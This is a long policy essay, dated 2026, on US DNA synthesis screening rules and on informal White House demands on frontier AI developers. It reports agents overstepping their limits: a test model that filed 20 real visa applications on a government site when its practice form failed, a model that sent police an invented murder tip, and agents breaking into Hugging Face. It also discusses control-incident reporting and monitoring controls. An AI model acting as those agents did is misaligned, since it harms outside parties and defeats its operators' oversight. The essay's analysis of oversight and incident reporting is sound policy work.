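President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). OSTP presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology. The main concern is that AI models lower the skill a person needs to make a dangerous pathogen.

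The evidence for this concern is mixed. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But answering these questions well doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. In a 2025 laboratory study, models often gave participants wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Models have improved much since then, so the study is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 would do the same.

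Research published in 2025 found that screening software needed updating to catch some AI-designed sequences, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The case for screening doesn't depend entirely on AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private safeguards to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. The stated purpose of Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, May 2025), was to restrict dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Two administrations therefore had different reasons for making much the same demand.

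### From voluntary guidance to a condition on federal money

Suppliers began screening orders before any government required it. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010 and followed it with *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which set out baseline standards for the industry and best practices for everyone else involved.

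The April 2024 framework attached a consequence to screening for the first time by making purchase from a compliant supplier a condition of federal life-science funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The condition also covered benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory. From 26 April 2025, researchers with grants from the main science agencies would probably have to check that their supplier complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers could attest to this themselves, as Eurofins Genomics did in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a statement for customers who needed it to meet their grant conditions.

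Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and told officials to write enforcement mechanisms into federal funding agreements. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan also called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, and for a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

The 90 days ended in August 2025, but the replacement came 15 months later. In the meantime it was hard to tell how much of the 2024 framework still applied. The health department said on its page only that agencies would revise or replace it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the framework as scrapped, whereas Ram was still warning suppliers in October 2026 about its stricter standard. About three weeks after that standard was due, the White House replaced the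 whole framework. Suppliers that had redesigned their screening for October then had new requirements to study.

The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in detail. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone they pass that funding on to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

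To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report orders it cannot clear, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so a supplier cannot ignore a flag without the authorities knowing. New benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorized, apart from limited offline use.

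A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. That law lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a laboratory manager who knows that a university bought from an uncertified supplier may have a financial reason to sue.

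Specialists saw both real progress and large gaps in the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time, according to 王. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Esvelt expected a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions, work that a calculation of suppliers' spending would not include.

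### Bills that would bind every supplier

Congress has considered a general mandate for several years. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741.

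Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* lists four main parts of the bill. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, order a review of existing federal powers, and have the executive branch start filling the gaps that the review finds. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, an entry in a bill tracker, gives maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. It also mentions audits and a system that would address the gap that worries Esvelt by detecting split orders while protecting customers' privacy.

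In November NTI urged the sponsors to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aim to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

Another House bill, H.R. 3029, would support voluntary screening standards. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", which is accurate because the bill would not require anyone to screen. S. 3741 would require screening, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it as a step towards "clear regulations". Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article, also supports a mandate but describes it more softly, as codifying what responsible companies already do.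 A company that already screens voluntarily may notice little change under a mandate, but it would no longer be allowed to stop.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government published screening guidance on 8 October 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The guidance describes good screening practice for suppliers, but it is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would legally require suppliers in the EU market to screen, regardless of who pays for the DNA. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

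| Instrument | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science money | Replaced in November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292 | Federal agencies | Led to the 2026 policy, 15 months late |
| AI Action Plan, biosecurity part | Nobody directly | The 2026 policy adopts its call for enforcement |
| US national policy of 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money | Phasing in until October 2027 |
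| S. 3741 | DNA suppliers | Not law by mid-November |
| UK guidance | Nobody, as a legal duty | Voluntary since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU market | Proposed in December 2025 |

The American policy is therefore stricter on universities with federal grants than the British guidance is, but looser on private laboratories than the European proposal would be.

### When refusing is a real option

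Both US administrations wrote of "encouraging" suppliers to screen orders. The word is accurate for suppliers, since no law punishes one that declines, but much less accurate for their customers.

The usual defence of a funding condition is that nobody has to take the money. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984). The college took no direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their tuition with federal grants. The Court held that the college's financial aid programme therefore had to obey the federal ban on sex discrimination in education, and that the college could avoid the condition by giving up the grants. The college later replaced the grants with private money.

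A DNA supplier is in a similar position, because the condition reaches it through customers who spend federal money. It can also refuse, but how much business it loses depends on who its customers are. A supplier that sells almost entirely to privately funded drug companies loses little, while for one that depends on university laboratories, certification works much like a licence to trade.

A large research university has little practical ability to refuse federal grants, which may total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Supreme Court has recognized that an offer of money can leave the recipient no real choice. *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned a threat to withdraw all federal funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from states that declined to expand it. The money made up over a tenth of the average state's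 budget. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the threat to "a gun to the head", and the Court ruled it unconstitutional.

That ruling protects states, so a private university couldn't rely on it directly. But its reasoning provides a workable test, which is whether the recipient could carry on without the money. Most research universities would have to close laboratories if they lost it.

The government can reply that, like any customer, it is only deciding how people spend its money. This is persuasive for a rule about DNA bought with a federal grant, but less so when the penalty for one purchase is the loss of unrelated grants for five years, because the government is then using the money as leverage over the institution's conduct.

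Officials have a practical reason to work through funding, since they lack clear legal authority over laboratories that take no federal money. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called for clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis, perhaps under existing laws on dangerous pathogens. It also welcomed Trump's instruction to prepare legislative proposals within 180 days. The White House could impose a funding condition without a new statute, but a later president can undo it just as easily.

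### The case for a universal mandate

Many suppliers want Congress to make screening mandatory across the industry. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, all large companies, have endorsed S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Gammack calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. The 2026 policy doesn't remove this problem, because suppliers that sell only to private customers still have no legal duty to screen.

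In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) were among the signers of an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Their support is evidence that they take the risk seriously, but they gave up little by signing. ChinaTalk notes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than on model developers.

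The suppliers' support is also partly self-interested. Established companies have already paid for their screening systems, and a mandate would impose the same expense on cheaper rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the challenges for screening policy. But AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards work against capture, and that new suppliers can use free screening tools such as SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism. Free software lowers the cost of entry, but suppliers must still pay someone to review flagged orders, which accounts for most of the cost in the calculation above.

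A national mandate might also send orders abroad. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer who wants to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, are under no explicit mandate to screen.

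Supporters reply that a mandate could cover everyone who sells to American customers, so foreign suppliers would have to screen orders or lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins thinks such requirements may spread screening around the world through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. The mandate would help with orders shipped to the United States as long as customs officers could stop parcels from suppliers that didn't comply, but small tubes of DNA are easy to post. It would not affect orders between two foreign countries unless the supplier decided to screen all its customers to protect its American sales.

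Complete coverage is probably out of reach for now. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want to keep bad actors from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. That aim conflicts with certifying only part of the market, because laboratories have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who knows this can work out which are not. A universal mandate would ease the conflict by leaving fewer suppliers uncertified.

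Gronvall raises a more basic objection, that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her objection is a reason to expect less from screening, but it doesn't justify leaving half the market unscreened.

### Applying the five questions

The answers under the 2026 policy depend on whose position one considers.

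A laboratory has a duty only if it accepts federal life-science money. The standard is clear once NIST has written the details, and it covers all recipients as a class. Officials can check purchases, and the penalties are severe. The duty is regulation in the broad sense for any recipient that could not survive without the money. Because it is a condition on grants, it is exempt from notice and comment.

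A supplier that sells to those laboratories has no direct legal duty to become certified. But officials set a detailed standard for suppliers, gather information about them through test orders from NIST, and correct departures from the standard by cutting off a failing supplier's sales to federally funded customers. The policy therefore regulates these suppliers too, in the broad sense, even though it formally addresses someone else.

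The policy is only advisory for privately funded laboratories and for suppliers that serve only such laboratories, and nobody checks whether they follow it. It states that agencies should encourage wider use of screening but provides no means of doing so.

S. 3741 would remove most of these distinctions. Suppliers themselves would have to screen orders, and the Commerce Department would enforce this duty with fines. The department would also have to set its requirements by rule, normally through notice and comment. That process would give the companies that screen DNA a formal say in how they do it, which current policy does not guarantee.

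## Voluntary agreements and demands without a statute

Most of what the federal government asked of frontier developers in 2026 had no basis in an AI statute. A developer that gets a request from the White House often has to guess what officials will do if it refuses, whereas a university considering whether to refuse a funding condition can read the terms and work out how much money it would lose.

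### What makes a demand voluntary

Whether a demand is voluntary depends on whether the company may lawfully refuse and on how much refusing would harm it. If an employer invites staff to a barbecue on Saturday, the staff can lawfully decline and lose nothing by it. If the employer asks for unpaid help on Saturday, a week before deciding on promotions, the staff can still lawfully decline, but some will fear that it would hurt their chances of promotion.

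Officials who call a demand "voluntary" usually mean only that refusing is lawful. How much a developer loses by refusing is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each with the normal or morally expected course of events. If the National Security Agency helps only participating developers with their security, it is making an offer, because a developer that stays out loses a benefit it had no claim to. If an official cancels a developer's existing contracts because it stayed out, the official has carried out a threat, because the developer is worse off than it had a right to expect.

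US courts face a similar problem when officials pressure private companies to silence someone. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers and banks, had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The justices considered Vullo's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences.

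The ruling concerns the suppression of speech, so it would not directly help a developer that objected to having its model tested. But the same considerations help distinguish persuasion from coercion on any subject.

### Executive Order 14409

The June order began as a proposal much closer to a licence. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company may sell it.

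Two weeks later, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a plan for a voluntary framework, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. He postponed the signing that day because he disliked parts of the order and did not want to weaken the country's position in the AI competition, the Miami Herald reported. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. It did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out.

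Under the text in the Federal Register, the framework works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
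4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March 2027, government access could start on 30 January, and the public release might not come until April. Because the threshold is classified, a developer will find it hard to judge on its own whether a model is covered. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer that wants a firm answer has to approach the government.

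Refusal is lawful under the order because Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing. But that clause limits only how officials may read the section on frontier models. Agencies keep their powers under statutes, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The framework was due by 1 August, but two days later company representatives were still waiting to review a draft. The White House had not published how companies would submit models, how officials would test them or what might follow from the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The administration moved faster on another part of the order. By mid-July it had announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White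 House Says* (2026).

By November the government was apparently testing models under the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and two other senior officials discussed the tests at a White House meeting on 12 November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian account of a Bloomberg report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre run the tests. The tests can affect when the most capable models reach the market, but Emergent is a software vendor with a news blog, so its account of them is weak evidence.

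The testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics would influence its findings, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring it more money.

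The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary framework could fail if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. To reach developers that declined to take part, Congress would have to require tests before release.

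### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September asks companies to supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that commits each signatory to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
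- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord and also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who examine different things and both say they had kept the promise.

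The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The companies accepted a timetable at their meeting with officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they were to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

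The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do less to ensure a good audit. A company that gives its auditor a week and a few documents would meet the December date, and so would one that gives months of access to unreleased models. The minimum standards are also internal, so each company may be setting its own.

Earlier promises to the White House had uneven results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17 per cent. This figure probably understates what companies did, because the researchers could score only what companies disclosed,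 and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the wide range of scores between companies.

A company can lawfully refuse to sign the Accord, and refusing may do it little harm, since neither Microsoft nor Amazon is on the list of signatories. Withdrawing after signing would probably do more harm, because the company would have to explain to customers and the president why it no longer wanted an auditor.

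### The October demand

The Super Intelligence Force made its demand five days after Trump named its leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority. But its leaders have statutory powers in their other jobs. The FTC, for example, can investigate and sue companies.

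The demand followed an accident in testing. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the applications itself on 8 October.

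The next day the Force's leaders demanded immediate disclosure and repair. They described this as a critical national security obligation and called for full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish account of the Axios report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also quotes them as saying that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated".

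Press accounts mention no statute behind the demand. Even PJ Media, an outlet friendly to Trump, criticized the lack of stated penalties in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Existing criminal law covers some of what a model might do, such as breaking into a computer, but these crimes usually require intent, and Anthropic had not intended to file anything. Laws against breaking into computers also do not require anyone to report a model that did so by accident.

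It was also unclear when the duty to report "immediately" would begin. In another test, on 18 July, an Anthropic model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. If the state laws covered a similar incident, reporting it nine days after discovery would meet California's 15-day limit but miss New York's 72-hour limit, and neither limit would have made Anthropic find the tip sooner.

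The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force would commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. Michael took charge of designing the reporting system. According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

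On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including a definition of what companies should report. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions caused mainly by an attacker do not count, for example when someone hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

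The practices also cover near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident.

By 12 November the Force had moved from warnings to incentives. At a meeting, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Shorouk News reported that an unnamed official had told Bloomberg that the agencies' existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael also described progress at the meeting on national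 standards for developers to report safety incidents. Soon afterwards, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still not announced a mandatory requirement.

The offer of leniency addresses the legal risk of reporting candidly. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company learned of it and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere could use it to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show what the company knew.

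Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details from the reports before sharing them. If a pilot reports promptly and the violation was unintentional, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. This works partly because pilots know the terms in advance and NASA does not punish anyone.

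The November advice is less reliable. It went to federal agencies, so it cannot stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and an agency could later change its position. Congress can give stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share certain information about digital threats, but as of November it was due to lapse in early December.

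### How a promise acquires legal force

A company that signs the Accord breaks no law by failing to hire an auditor, but several older bodies of law may apply once it has made a public promise.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that an outsider has checked its models, the FTC can accuse it of deception. The FTC usually seeks an order first and fines the company if it then disobeys. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy. A promise must be specific enough to be shown false, however, so a promise to have an auditor on 31 December is easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" controls. If the companies repeat the December commitments to the public, the Accord will be easier to enforce than it was in September.

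Investors can also rely on what a company says. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. If the registration statement for such an offering contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have good reason to check any description of its audits.

Contract law is less useful for enforcing the Accord. American courts generally enforce a promise when each side gives something in return, but the commitments in the Accord all come from the companies, so a court would probably not treat it as a contract with the government. But a bank that buys an AI service can write the same controls into its purchase agreement and sue if the developer ignores them.

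The government can do this too when it buys AI. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information, for example, doesn't bind private companies on its own, but the Defense Department has made it a term of many contracts. It could do the same with the October practices on incidents. A contractor that billed for a service and falsely claimed it complied would then risk a suit under the False Claims Act.

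Negligence law can in effect hold companies to a promise that only others made. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios, which would have given them the weather forecast. The owners argued that most tugs carried no radios. Judge Learned Hand held them responsible anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Liability is easier to establish when the leading companies have adopted the precaution. If an unaudited model causes harm in 2028, the injured person can point to six companies that promised audits in 2026. A jury need not accept this as proof of carelessness, but the developer would have to explain why it didn't have the model audited.

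Fear of retaliation can pressure companies even without a legal basis, and it may matter more than any of these laws. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic's cooperation a few months later gave it only limited protection. According to a person close to the company, it tested its Fable 5 model with the government and got approval to release it. The June export controls still covered that model and one other.

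The blacklisting was about military use, and the official reason for the June action was foreign military intelligence, so neither proves that a developer would suffer for declining a pre-release test. But the possibility alone may be enough to persuade a company's managers. To use invented figures, if they think there is a one in ten chance that refusal would bring an order costing $1 billion in sales, the expected cost is $100 million, far more than a month of government access would probably cost them. Companies might therefore all join a voluntary framework.

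### The case for informal demands

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known defence of this way of governing in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that warning letters, public statements and similar pressure can be legitimate, and are most useful when a technology or business model is new and the facts are changing quickly, because an agency that writes a rule too early may lock its mistakes into law. He thought these methods were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

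AI development in 2026 fits his description of a fast-changing industry. The Force stated its expectations one day after Anthropic reported the visa applications, and three agencies published detailed practices a week later. By contrast, the 2022 law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of what to report. If the October practices cover too much or too little, NIST can revise them without a new round of public comment.

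Informal arrangements may also produce better information. Engineers can discuss an unfinished model with government testers without first settling which documents the law requires. A company that expects a fine for every reported mistake has less reason to speak openly.

The need to act quickly doesn't explain everything the administration left out, though. Officials could have stated in October which incidents they meant, what companies should report and what would happen to those that didn't, even if they planned to revise those details a month later. The warning was quick partly because it omitted them. Wu's argument also weakens over time, because officials learn from the reports they receive. After a year or two of control incidents, it will be harder to argue that the facts are still too uncertain for a rule.

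### The case against

A company that wants to challenge a federal agency in court normally needs a final decision with legal consequences. A request formally has no such consequences, so a judge may dismiss the case even if the company felt that it had no choice. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove their posts lost because they could not link particular removals closely enough to that pressure. *Vullo* shows that such a claim can succeed in principle, but the remedy may be weak. When the case returned to an appeals court in 2025, the judges held that Vullo herself was immune from damages.

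Most developers would hesitate to sue anyway. They sell to the government, need its permission for some exports and may soon want its approval for a new model.

Informal demands also make unequal treatment hard to detect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which did far more damage than 20 unprocessed visa forms, but the Force issued its public warning after Anthropic's disclosure. The difference may be innocent, since the Force did not exist in July. With a published rule, an outsider could compare the two cases and more easily tell whether officials had a good reason to treat them differently or were acting on a grudge.

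People outside the negotiations have even less influence. In August, officials planned to let representatives of leading AI companies review the draft testing framework. In ordinary rulemaking, a small developer, a hospital or a university researcher could have read the draft and objected to it.

These objections apply to demands that are too weak as well as those that are too strong. If officials quietly decide not to pursue an incident, others may not know about the decision and so can't question it.

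### A self-regulatory body

Some of these problems might be easier to solve if an industry body wrote and enforced the standards. The companies that signed the Accord have agreed to meet to develop standards, but so far they have no joint institution that can inspect or punish a signatory.

Dean Ball proposed a more formal arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give companies a reason to join without threats from officials. The plan would need legislation, because neither a private body nor the White House can take away people's right to sue.

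American finance has a stronger version in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for stockbrokers, examines their firms, and can fine or expel them. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties, so a broker can appeal a penalty to the Commission. An AI developer that receives an informal warning has no such appeal.

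The nuclear industry is a closer parallel in how severe an accident can be. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants and compares their safety, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies had a strong common interest in safety because one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. A government regulator with the power to close a plant also backed up the institute.

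AI developers share the first of these conditions, but no federal regulator has the power to shut down an unsafe model. They are also fierce competitors, so if six of them agreed to delay releases or refuse business to an uncertified rival, antitrust authorities might view the agreement as a cartel. Congress could pass a statute allowing such cooperation for safety purposes, but it would then effectively be creating a regulator.

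### The five questions applied

The answers for the three demands were as follows in December 2026.

| | June framework | The Accord | October demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty? | No | No, although Trump calls it "morally binding" | Officials assert one but name no law |
| Is there a standard? | Partly, with a classified threshold | Four layers and some dates, with few details | Report "immediately", with incidents left undefined |
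| Whom does it bind? | Nobody, but any developer can join | Nobody legally, but six companies have signed | All AI companies, according to the Force |
| Does anyone check? | The government tests the models | Auditors and board committees, once in place | No reporting system in operation yet |
| What follows from breach? | Nothing stated | Bad publicity, and perhaps a deception suit | Unspecified consequences |

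None of the three is likely to count as a regulation under Executive Order 12866, because none has the force of law. Whether they count as regulation in the broad sense varies. The June framework already sets a standard of sorts and gathers information through tests. If officials keep objecting to models, the framework becomes regulation for any developer that changes a model or delays its release in response, even if the government publishes no rule.

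The Accord is closer to self-regulation. Under Julia Black's definition, which allows private bodies to regulate, it will count as regulation if the auditors apply a usable standard and the board committees make managers fix what the auditors find. If the companies ignore the auditors, it will remain a pledge. The government's role has also grown since September. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and the December dates came out of a meeting with officials.

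The October demand was mostly a threat when the Force made it, with no agreed standard and no way to check who complied. The practices published a week later offer a possible standard, and Michael's reporting system could be used to check compliance. If officials then pursue companies that fail to report, the demand will work as regulation in the broad sense. They would still need a statute, or a rule based on one, to make refusal unlawful.

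## Export-control letters as licensing by another route

Officials can sometimes use existing law to make it illegal for AI developers to refuse their demands. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of frontier models.

### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

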